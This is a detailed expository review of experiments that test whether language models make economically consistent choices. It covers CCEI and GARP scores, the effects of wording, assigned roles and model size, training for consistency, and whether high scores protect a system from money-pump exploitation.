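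In the listed version, the model picked one of 11 bundles on the budget line. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the list would run from (0, 20) through (8, 18) and (16, 16) to (80, 0). The prompt showed only each bundle's final payoffs, without points or rates of return.

The table gives the average CCEI for each version and the price correlation for the two new versions. In the baseline, this correlation was below −0.95 in every domain.

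| Domain | CCEI, baseline | CCEI, inverted prices | CCEI, 11 options | Price correlation, inverted prices | Price correlation, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | −0.053 | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | −0.116 | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.267 | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | −0.499 | −0.533 |

Random choosers average about 0.72 on these budgets, so the model scored below that average in the social task when prices were inverted. The positive correlation there means it tended to buy relatively more of whichever payoff was more expensive. In that task, 88 percent of the runs scored below 0.9.

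Both changes also made people less consistent, significantly lowering their scores in the risk and time tasks, but regressions confirmed that the model's scores fell further.

The coarseness of the list does not explain the model's lower scores. The list always includes an option within 5 points of a split proportional to the returns, and a model that chose that option every time would still have a CCEI of at least about 0.989.

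### Habits that would still score 1

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model falls back on phrases that are common in its training text. "Equal split" often appears in discussions of dividing money, so the model might choose the midpoint when prices are unfamiliar. When given a list, it might choose the first or last option because "all or nothing" often appears with lists of options.

But a model that chose an even split in every round would score 1, because that rule always passes GARP. So would a model that always took the first option, because the list ran in the same order each time and its first option put everything on the second good. An even split would also give a price correlation of −1, far from the correlations that Chen and colleagues observed with inverted prices.

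The conjecture therefore works only if the model switched between habits. If it took the first option when the second good was more expensive, and the last option when the first good was more expensive, it would buy only the more expensive good. That rule scored at most 0.25 in an earlier example.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that smaller models consistently picked the first option whatever its attributes, and excludes them from its main analysis partly for that reason. Whether such a habit lowers an efficiency score depends on how the experimenter orders the list. It amounts to choosing at random when the order is random, as in Seror's moral survey, but looks perfectly rational when the list always runs from one end of the budget line to the other.

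Alternatively, the model may have misread the inverted numbers. In the baseline it divided its points roughly in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt. If it did the same with 1.25 and 5, it would put 20 points on A and 80 on B, and get 16 dollars from each. This mistake leads to equal quantities of both goods on every budget, so it also produces a score of 1.

Again, the score falls only if the model treats the numbers as prices in some rounds and as returns in others. One misread round has the same effect as the transposed answer in the earlier example, which lowered an otherwise perfect score to 0.83 or less.

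A model could score low without any switching if it always put all its points on the larger number, because it would then buy the more expensive good when prices are inverted. The positive correlation in the social task partly fits this rule. However, in a sample answer Chen and colleagues published for that task, the model did the opposite, giving all its points to itself at the cheaper rate. The averages show that the model stopped choosing consistently, but not which mixture of rules or errors replaced the old pattern.

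### One prompt or many turns

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested two format changes on four newer models. One condition put all 25 questions in a single prompt instead of asking them one at a time, as in the baseline. The other replaced free answers with a list of 21 splits in steps of 5 points.

| Model and task | Baseline | One prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
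| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Neither change moved GPT-4o's or DeepSeek's average score by more than 0.006. Both changes significantly lowered the two small models' scores in both tasks. With one prompt, Qwen's risk score and Llama's social score were close to those of random choosers.

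The researchers suggest that a single prompt gives a model less support for reasoning in sequence. A simpler possible explanation is that a small model loses track of which round it is answering. It has to match each of 25 answers in a row to the right pair of returns, and an answer that fits a neighboring round's prices can easily contradict the others. The average scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A single prompt does not always lead to low scores, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-perfect baseline scores in 2023 probably came from single prompts.

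Asking one question at a time may also raise scores because the model can imitate its earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how models' earlier answers influence their later ones, including in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling one internal component at the first token of an answer left between 31 and 53 percent of the measured influence, depending on how the prompt framed the task, while disabling a random component left almost all of it. Small models may therefore score high in many-turn tests partly because they can continue a pattern.

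The 2025 researchers conclude that progress from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o eliminated the harm from listing the options. However, their list was easier to use than the 2023 list, which showed only payoffs. The 2025 list offered the same 21 splits in every round, such as (80, 20), and the prompt still stated the returns, so a model could apply the proportional rule and pick the nearest split. The 2025 experiment also had no version with inverted prices, so it does not show whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek would have withstood the change that lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 0.698.

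The models' choices may also change even when their scores do not. In a second set of experiments, the same researchers had the four models play games such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Listing the options significantly changed the models' decisions in 11 of 20 comparisons, and the affected models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

Examples and stakes had smaller effects. The baseline prompt included a worked example that gave 90 points to one side and 10 to the other. Removing it made no significant difference in the risk task. In the social task, GPT-4o's score rose slightly, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's fell.

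Raising the stakes had a substantial effect only on Qwen. Its risk score fell to 0.932 at 10 times the original returns, 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. Its social score fell less, from 0.994 to 0.935 at the largest stakes. The worked example kept its original returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars, and the growing mismatch between the example and the questions may have contributed to these declines.

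### Assigned roles

In 2023, Chen and colleagues assigned GPT-3.5-Turbo eight different roles, including a female decision maker, a young child and someone with an elementary school education. None of the roles changed its efficiency scores, price correlations or estimated preferences. In 2025, researchers tested the same eight roles on four models and added six occupations, such as mathematician, each with a list of typical duties. They found no significant effect on the CCEI in 112 comparisons with the baseline.

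The roles did affect the models in the games, where they made a significant difference in about 100 of 280 comparisons. Occupations had an effect more often than demographic roles did. A role can change what a model prefers without making its choices less consistent, so these effects are compatible with the stable efficiency scores. The scores would also have stayed stable if the models had ignored their roles in the budget tasks.

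*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) shows that a measurement can easily miss a role's influence. The paper uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a model's answer among the parts of the prompt. In a choice between flights, a one-sentence persona received only about 1 percent of the credit, even though it changed how the model responded to the flights.

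*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that assigned roles had a large effect on budget choices. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini different role descriptions and tested each resulting agent in 100 runs of 25 budget tasks. The average CCEI was 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two versions of a basic agent without a specialty. Andrews cites this as evidence that specialized roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

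There are strong reasons to doubt these numbers. Wen's table lists Chen and colleagues' GPT results as a CCEI of 0.873 with 3 violations, but the original averages were between 0.997 and 0.999, and between 5 and 19 runs per domain violated GARP. The table's two numbers are also inconsistent with each other, because if 3 of 100 runs violated GARP, the other 97 scored 1 and the average could not be below 0.97. The table also gives human subjects an average of 0.960, lower than their average in any of the original four domains.

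The biotechnology expert's result has a similar problem. The table lists 88 violations. If this means that 88 of the 100 runs had violations, as it appears to in the other rows, then the other 12 runs scored 1 and contributed 0.12 to the average of 0.127. The 88 runs with violations must then have averaged less than 0.01.

An agent that spent all its points could not get such a score on the budgets of the 2023 experiment. Returns in that experiment range from 0.1 to 1, so a bundle that costs 100 points in one round costs at least 10 points in any other. At efficiency levels below 0.1, no comparisons between rounds remain, so there can be no contradiction, and even the worst run scores at least 0.1. Wen based the tasks on that experiment but may have used a different price range.

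A formatting or parsing error could explain scores near zero. If the software cannot read two of an agent's answers, it might record each as zero units of both goods while still counting 100 points as the budget. Each empty bundle would have cost nothing in the other round, so the two answers would contradict each other at every efficiency level above 0, and the CCEI would be 0. Wen's results don't confirm that this happened, but it would produce such scores whatever the agent preferred.

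Wen's explanation is that specialists pursue the goals of their field at the expense of overall rationality, for instance by spending too much on safety. But an agent that always spent its whole budget on safety would score 1. A conflict between goals lowers the score only if the agent resolves it differently from round to round.

The basic agents had no expert role but still violated GARP in 99 and 70 of their 100 runs, which suggests a problem with the setup as a whole. The evidence therefore favors the finding that ordinary roles have little effect on efficiency scores, at least for the models tested. A detailed role with conflicting instructions could still lower the scores, but Wen's data do not establish that.

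### Misunderstanding or unstable preferences

GPT-3.5-Turbo may have scored lower in the reworded tasks because it didn't understand what the options were. In that case, the baseline score could still reflect a stable preference that the new wording obscured. Or the model may have understood the options but had no preference between them that stayed the same from one description to the next, in which case the high baseline score describes its response to a single wording.

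The comprehension tests suggest that the model did not simply misunderstand the tasks. With inverted prices, it correctly calculated that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar return 72 dollars, and Chen and colleagues found no mistakes in any version. But the tests let the model write out its calculations, while the tasks asked only for the two numbers of points. A model may get a calculation right when it can write out the steps and still get it wrong when it has to answer immediately.

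One published answer includes both the model's calculation and its choice. In the time task with returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the model put 75 points on today and 25 on next month. When the same prices were stated in inverted form, it put 40 on today and 60 on next month, even though it correctly calculated that this would return 32 dollars now and 12 dollars later.

The results with listed options also suggest unstable preferences, because these options show the payoffs and require no conversion. In sample answers for the time, social and food tasks, the model preferred (40, 10) to (72, 2), citing balance or fairness, but the utility functions that fit its baseline choices rank (72, 2) higher in all three. These are single answers, so they don't show how often the model's preferences change in this way.

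An efficiency score can miss this kind of instability. Two different splits of the same budget do not violate GARP, because both cost 100 points and the chooser could be indifferent between them. If a model followed the proportional rule in one wording and bought equal quantities in the other, it would score 1 in each. A researcher would see the conflict only by pooling choices from both wordings across different budgets, or by comparing the answers directly.

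Buchanan and Foster presented portfolio choices to seven open-weight models in the original wording, as a compact table and in a neutral wording. In every version, all seven models rejected portfolios that were worse on both return and risk, and their transitivity scores were about 0.89 or higher. All three versions were evidently clear enough for the models to do this, but the wording changed how some of them weighed return against risk.

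Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. Its estimated risk aversion was 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.0058 in the neutral version and 0.0002 in the table. By these estimates, in both sentence versions the model prefers a portfolio with an 8 percent expected return and a 10 percent standard deviation to one with 12 and 30 percent. In the table, it prefers the second, riskier portfolio. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions.

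A change of wording can matter even when the task requires no calculation. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* reports that writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200" led one model, Muse Glimmer, to treat the price as smaller when choosing between flights.

Some evidence suggests that models are inconsistent partly because they misunderstand the options. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens complied substantially better with the axioms of expected utility. This supports that explanation if extra reasoning mainly helps models work out what the options are. But the extra reasoning could also help them notice and repair conflicts between their answers. And in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, asking for an explanation first made the position effect larger.

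A budget experiment could separate the two explanations by adding options that no sensible preference would favor. With inverted prices, a researcher could add a third asset that pays out exactly when Asset A does but needs 2 points per dollar instead of 1.25. Whatever the model's attitude to risk, it should put no points on the third asset. The researcher could also ask the model to state the payoffs of each allocation and then let it revise its answer.

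If the model misunderstood the prices, it would sometimes buy the inferior asset, and its choices would return to the baseline pattern once it stated the payoffs correctly. If it had no stable preference, it would avoid the inferior asset and state the payoffs correctly, but how it divided its points would still change with the wording.

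## Model size, model generation and training for consistency

In the 2025 budget experiment, the two large models generally scored higher than the two small ones. The table gives the baseline averages from *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* and each model's temperature.

| Model | CCEI, risk | CCEI, social | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.3 |
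| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.6 |

Qwen has about 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and Llama has about 8 billion. DeepSeek-V3 was the largest open model when the researchers chose it, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored significantly higher than the 2023 human subjects in both tasks. Qwen did so only in the social task, and Llama scored lower than those subjects in the risk task.

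Comparing these four models cannot isolate the effect of size, because they also come from different companies, were trained on different text and ran at different temperatures. Llama and Qwen are almost the same size, yet their risk scores differ by 0.027, with the smaller model scoring higher. That gap is larger than the 0.020 between Qwen and the two large models. In the social task, Qwen matched GPT-4o. A cleaner experiment would compare several sizes of one model family, trained on the same text by the same method.

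The scores also leave almost no room to measure progress between generations. GPT-3.5-Turbo already averaged 0.998 for risk and 0.997 for social choices in 2023, so a newer model could gain at most 0.003 on either task, however much more coherent it was. Other consistency tests leave more room, and researchers have run them on many more models.

### Does consistency grow with scale?

The best-known evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who regard the earlier budget experiments as too narrow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events, presenting each pair in both orders. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a fitted utility function predicted their choices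 more accurately. The share of triples of events in which a model's preferences formed a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models.

A chooser that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, so 1 percent is far from random. But the cycle rate also depends on how reliably a model's answers follow its preferences. Suppose a chooser has one fixed ranking and follows it in 70 percent of its answers, with each answer drawn independently. Then 21 percent of triples form a cycle. If it follows the ranking 99 percent of the time, the rate is 1 percent. Part of the improvement with scale could therefore come from models answering more decisively, without any change in how coherent their rankings are.

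Small models may also have trouble with the task itself. A model that always answers "A" appears to choose at random once the researcher averages over both orders of the options. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. Models with higher scores on a general capability index had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). After the researchers excluded six models with a strong preference for one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For choices between work assignments, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25.

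Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whether the cause is position bias or conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for describing behavior, but those results don't show whether capable models have more orderly preferences or are simply better at reading a list of two options.

Buchanan and Foster tested two pairs of models from the same families, which removes many of the differences between companies. An index of 1 means perfect consistency.

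| Model | Transitivity | Odds stable after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 |

In both families, the larger model was slightly more transitive, but its odds of choosing one portfolio over another changed more when the researchers added an irrelevant third portfolio. The larger models had stronger preferences, so the same disturbance moves their odds further. To account for this, we can convert each change in the odds into the extra expected return that would have had the same effect. By this rough measure, adding the third portfolio had the same effect as about 4 percentage points of return for the small Llama, 3 for the large one, and 2.5 for both Qwens. Relative to the strength of their preferences, the larger models were therefore at least as stable as the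 smaller ones.

### Graded options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 of the events from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set ranges from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, at a temperature of 0. A model passes for a given set and alternative if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

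The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time on average, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. In one case from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at the fourth level than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. The models evidently understood the ladders, because they picked the better of two versions 97.3 percent of the time when comparing them directly.

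These results are compatible with very low cycle rates. A model fails a ladder if it slips on any of the six steps. If slips were independent, a chance of about 8 percent per step would lower the pass rate to 59.5 percent. The steps are also small by design, while two events drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value. On average, a curve that never falls still accounted for 93 percent of the variation in a model's choices along a ladder.

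A trivial program can get a perfect pass rate, just as it can get a perfect efficiency score. A program that always answers "A" would choose the ladder option in exactly half the trials at every level, so that share would never decline and the program would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but its curves were unusually flat, and only 58 percent of them showed a statistically significant upward trend. Some of its passes probably came from choices that did not depend on the level.

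GLM-4.5 Base, which has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has the lowest pass rate, 10.1 percent. The paper's summary cites this as support for the view that such models contain many possible characters, from which later training selects one. However, the researchers measured this model's preferences from its internal probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure, and the result is hard to compare with the other models' results.

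The clearest evidence on size comes from tests of three versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Version | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent in these results. Mini did better than Standard in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed 60.0 percent of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, the training of a small model on a larger model's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They have no direct evidence for this, and they acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to identify.

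### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning made a larger difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family. Nano with reasoning passed more often than Standard without it. With reasoning, though, Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 76.0 to 80.1 percent, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Part of the gain may again come from flat curves. In all three GPT-5.4 versions, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend by about 9 to 12 percentage points. The models' choices on held-out comparisons also became easier to predict, so their answers did become more regular, but not necessarily more sensitive to differences between the levels.

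Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several model families on four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher across families and sizes.

The choices of Qwen3-4B, a small model they studied in detail, suggest how reasoning might do this. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value was higher. Its fitted utility was almost a straight line, so a second dollar counted for about as much as the first. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models generally maximize expected gains when nobody tells them what to aim for.

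A model that always maximizes the expected payoff gets a perfect score in the risk task, so reasoning could raise a budget score by replacing a vague preference with a short calculation. This is a real improvement in consistency, but it would not extend to choices with no obvious formula, such as weighing happiness against an alligator's life. On the ladders, reasoning helped least with religion and personal freedom, where the models were already least consistent.

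The consistency a model achieves through reasoning also depends on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear, it stopped gambling almost entirely. Always refusing to gamble is a consistent policy, and the emotional prompts reduced the model's axiom score only modestly. A model can satisfy the axioms under each of two prompts even if its preferences under one contradict those under the other.

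### Relation to budget scores

Larger models may even become less consistent when their answers become more human. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs.

In one version of a preference problem, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. In a second version, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

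Larger and newer models gave more of these human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave them on one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. Larger and newer models also gave more correct answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten rationally, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct statistical answers. The models are old, and the preference result is based on few questions, with Opus giving only one more human-like answer than Haiku. Still, the results give a reason to expect different trends for tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one.

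None of these experiments measured the CCEI, and they bear on it to different degrees:

- The ladder test is the closest relative. It combines a choice with the assumption that more of a good thing is better, which is also how GARP derives a contradiction. It has no prices or budgets, however.
- Cycle rates say less than one might expect about the existing budget scores, because budgets with two goods do not test longer cycles separately.
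- The expected utility axioms bear on the risk task, but they are stricter than GARP. A model could break them and still score 1.
- The framing problem concerns contradictions between two descriptions. A budget experiment with a single wording cannot detect them.

The results of Llama 3.1 8B show how little one test predicts another. The model had the lowest CCEI of the four in the 2025 experiment. Among Buchanan and Foster's 12 models, it had the most stable odds and was almost perfectly transitive, but it was about average on the ladders. Size did not predict success in Seror's moral survey either, where Llama 3.2 1B passed and GPT-4o failed. The evidence supports the conclusion that more capable models contradict themselves less in simple pairwise choices, partly because they handle the format better and answer more decisively. It does not show that coherence in general increases with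 size.

### Penalizing inconsistency during training

Developers could also train for consistency directly. Andrews proposes generating budget problems, collecting a model's allocations, calculating the CCEI and penalizing the shortfall from 1. In the simplest version, training would minimize

ordinary loss + λ(1 − CCEI),

where the ordinary loss measures errors on the model's other training tasks and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

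The method needs no correct answers or human ratings, because the contradictions are in the model's own choices. The CCEI changes gradually as the allocations change, so training can reward small improvements. Andrews suggests covering many settings, such as groceries, retirement savings and the division of time between tasks. A second model could search for budgets on which the first model's choices contradict each other. Andrews sets out the method and its mathematics but does not train a model with it.

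In the earlier example, where returns of 0.8 and 0.6 swap in the second round, a model that puts 34 points on the good with the higher return in each round gets a penalty of 0.05. The penalty falls to zero at 43 points, so training stops changing the model's choices even though it still spends most of its budget on the good with the lower return.

Splitting the budget evenly in every round would also remove the penalty, whatever the goods were, as would any of the other trivial programs that score 1. If the ordinary loss does not depend on how the model divides a budget, the penalty may only teach it one of these programs. Andrews accepts that the penalty does not favor any particular objective, and intends it to supplement other training signals.

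Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B shows that developers can also specify the objective. They trained one version to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious, and both came close to their targets. Both targets are perfectly coherent, but they can lead to different choices. Given one portfolio with an 8 percent expected return and a 10 percent standard deviation, and another with a 12 percent expected return and a 35 percent standard deviation, a model that met the first target would choose the riskier portfolio, while one that met the second would choose the safer one.

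Ordinary training may already push models toward consistency. A common method trains a separate reward model on human comparisons to give each possible answer a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this assumes more consistency than GARP requires. But a consistent reward does not guarantee that the language model trained on it will choose consistently. The survey, from March 2026, found no study that ran GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that assume less consistency.

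### Training on consistent data

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that a CCEI penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that human CCEIs are sensitive to the design of the test. They instead trained a model on examples that contain no violations.

They used Amazon's Chronos-2, a model that forecasts how a series of numbers will continue. They simulated 50,000 consumers, each facing 50 budgets for three goods. For each budget, the program drew random ways to spend all the money until it found one that satisfied GARP when combined with the consumer's earlier choices. The simulated consumers therefore had no tastes in common, though they all chose consistently.

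Aguiar and Kashaev then tested the forecasts on 154 people from a laboratory experiment. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the prices of the following rounds, and had it predict what the person would buy. Training on the simulated consumers reduced the average error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. In the 10-choice test, the forecasts improved for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 of the 154 made choices that satisfied GARP.

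GARP may not account for the whole improvement. The original Chronos-2 had no special training on budget data, so the retrained version may have improved just by learning that spending has to add up to a fixed budget. A third version, trained on simulated consumers who spent their whole budget at random, would separate the two effects. The experiment shows that consistent data can improve predictions of demand. But Chronos-2 only forecasts other people's choices, so the experiment does not test whether similar data would make a language model's own choices more consistent.

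### What a trained score is worth as evidence

If a developer trains a model to score 1, the score still correctly describes the choices tested, and Afriat's theorem still applies to them. But the score becomes much weaker evidence about the model's other choices.

Suppose that some models are consistent in all kinds of decisions and others in only a few. If every model in the first group passes a budget test and one in ten in the second does, a pass multiplies the odds that a model belongs to the first group by 10. If training on the test raises the second group's pass rate to nine in ten, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

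This can happen without anyone trying to improve the score. The instructions for the 2023 budget experiment are public, and training data may include similar problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) warns that reusing or closely paraphrasing test problems makes it hard to distinguish new ability from memorization. The paper compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Searching for identical text would not be enough for budget tasks, because every run has new prices and a model could learn a rule for answering them from old examples, such as dividing the points in proportion to the returns.

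Held-out tests, which use problems kept out of training, can restore some of the lost evidence, depending on how much those problems differ from the training problems. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience, gives agents five training tasks and five held-out tasks in the same simulated business. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may show only that the agent reused a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn.

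If a model was trained on two-good budgets stated as returns, the weakest test would be new prices in the same wording, because any learned rule would pass it. A better test would state the prices in inverted form and score those answers together with answers to the original wording. Budgets with three goods and many rounds would be harder still, as would a switch to graded options like those of Ajayi and colleagues.

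Researchers should run the same tests on a copy of the model without the consistency training to see what the training changed. They should also report which preferences fit the answers, since an even split in every round would pass most of the budget tests. The held-out problems must stay out of development, because a developer who keeps choosing the version that does best on them is indirectly training on them.

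There is a good case for consistency even if it comes from training. Someone who lets a model manage a portfolio needs its attitude to risk to stay the same from day to day, whether that attitude emerged by itself or a developer installed it. People also learn to be consistent, for instance by studying accounting or probability. Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if we can learn something about its choices in one situation from its choices in another, and they hope to use their ladders as a training signal. No utility function fits the choices of a model that contradicts itself. Andrews adds that once a model's choices are consistent, researchers can work out which utility functions fit them and check whether those functions are acceptable.

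## Whether a high score means a system cannot be exploited

Philosophers and economists have long argued that an inconsistent chooser will lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. An efficiency score near 1 does not show that a system is safe from such losses, because the score covers only the choices in the dataset, and a trader can pick other prices, wording or kinds of deal.

### From a contradiction to a money pump

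In Echenique's two-choice example, the chooser pays 1 for x₁ = (0.4, 0.8) at the first prices and 1 for x₂ = (1, 0) at the second. A trader who knows this in advance and already holds x₁ can profit by buying each bundle at the prices where the chooser buys the other. At the first prices, the trader sells x₁ for 1 and buys x₂ for 0.5. At the second prices, the trader sells x₂ for 1 and buys another x₁ for 0.8. The trader ends with the same stock as before and a profit of 0.7, which is 35 percent of the 2 that the chooser spent.

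The chooser can lose the same amount by swapping. Suppose it starts with x₂ and some cash. At the first prices x₂ is worth 0.5, so the chooser can sell it, add 0.5 and buy x₁. At the second prices x₁ is worth 0.8, so it can sell x₁, add 0.2 and buy x₂ back. It now owns x₂ again and has 0.7 less cash.

The money pump index expresses this loss as a share of spending. For a cycle of K choices, in which the chooser took each bundle when it could have afforded the next one, the index is

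MPI = Σₖ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ,

where the bundle after the last is the first. In the example, this is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. A dataset with many cycles has many such values. Lanier and colleagues explain that Echenique and two co-authors, who proposed the index in 2011, average over the cycles, while a later version takes the most profitable one.

The example has a CCEI of 0.8, which suggests a loss of 20 percent, but the actual loss is 35 percent. This is because the CCEI's shortfall from 1 equals the smallest saving in the cycle, here 0.2, while the trader collects every saving. The difference can be large. Suppose goods A and B return 0.8 and 1 per point in one round, and a model puts 96 of its 100 points on A and the rest on B. In another round they return 1 and 0.2, and the model puts all 100 points on B. The first bundle, (76.8, 4), would have cost 96.8 points in the second round,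 and the second bundle, (0, 20), would have cost 20 points in the first. The CCEI is 0.968, about the human average in the social task of the GPT experiment, yet a trader could take 83.2 of the 200 points, or 42 percent.

A system can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP, but only when there are exact ties. Money pump indices catch these cases because, as Andrews points out, they are positive exactly when GARP fails. In the earlier example, the consumer spent 12 on (4, 4) when (2, 5) cost 9, and a tie in the other purchase kept the CCEI at 1. The money pump index is 3/24, or 12.5 percent.

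If the consumer had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), the choices would satisfy GARP and the index would be zero. A trader who supplied both bundles could still make 2.97, because the other bundle would cost 3 less at the first purchase's prices and only 0.03 more at the second's. Lanier and colleagues count this as a money pump, in a wider sense than the 2011 index. It is a weaker case of exploitation, since one stable ranking fits both purchases and the consumer got the best bundle it could afford each time. Passing GARP therefore rules out a money pump built from the recorded choices only in the narrower sense of the 2011 index.

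### What a trader would need

The index measures how much money a trader could have taken from the recorded purchases. A trader can take money from a system in use only if it accepts the trades, repeats its choices and does not detect the pattern.

It is uncertain whether a system would accept trades that exploit it, because the models in the budget experiments spent imaginary points. A system with real money may have spending limits or a person who approves its orders. It may also treat an offer to swap two bundles differently from a request to divide a budget.

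Repetition matters because one loop takes only a share of two budgets. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a question on a discussion forum, lists possible reasons why clear cases among people are hard to find, including that the conditions are too specific and the gains on each transaction too small. Language models may be easier to exploit repeatedly than people, because a trader can approach many copies of the same model, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. The trader also does not have to predict each purchase. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, someone who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can make as much per round as someone who knows the exact sequence. But the prices still have to vary in the right way, and a seller who sets them may lose the business to a competitor.

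An agent that notices the pattern can stop a pump. Suppose an agent prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. It owns A, and a trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time for a small fee. An agent that considers each offer separately accepts all three, so it pays three fees and ends up with A again. An agent that looks ahead knows that if it swaps C for B, it will then swap B for A. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second swap and pays only one fee.

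Philosophers have tried to build money pumps that work despite this foresight. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz presents one that depends on a persistent exploiter. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty modifies the offers so that the argument relies on dominance, the principle that one should not take an option that is worse whatever happens. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but defends others, and argues that an agent cannot easily escape by making a plan and sticking to it.

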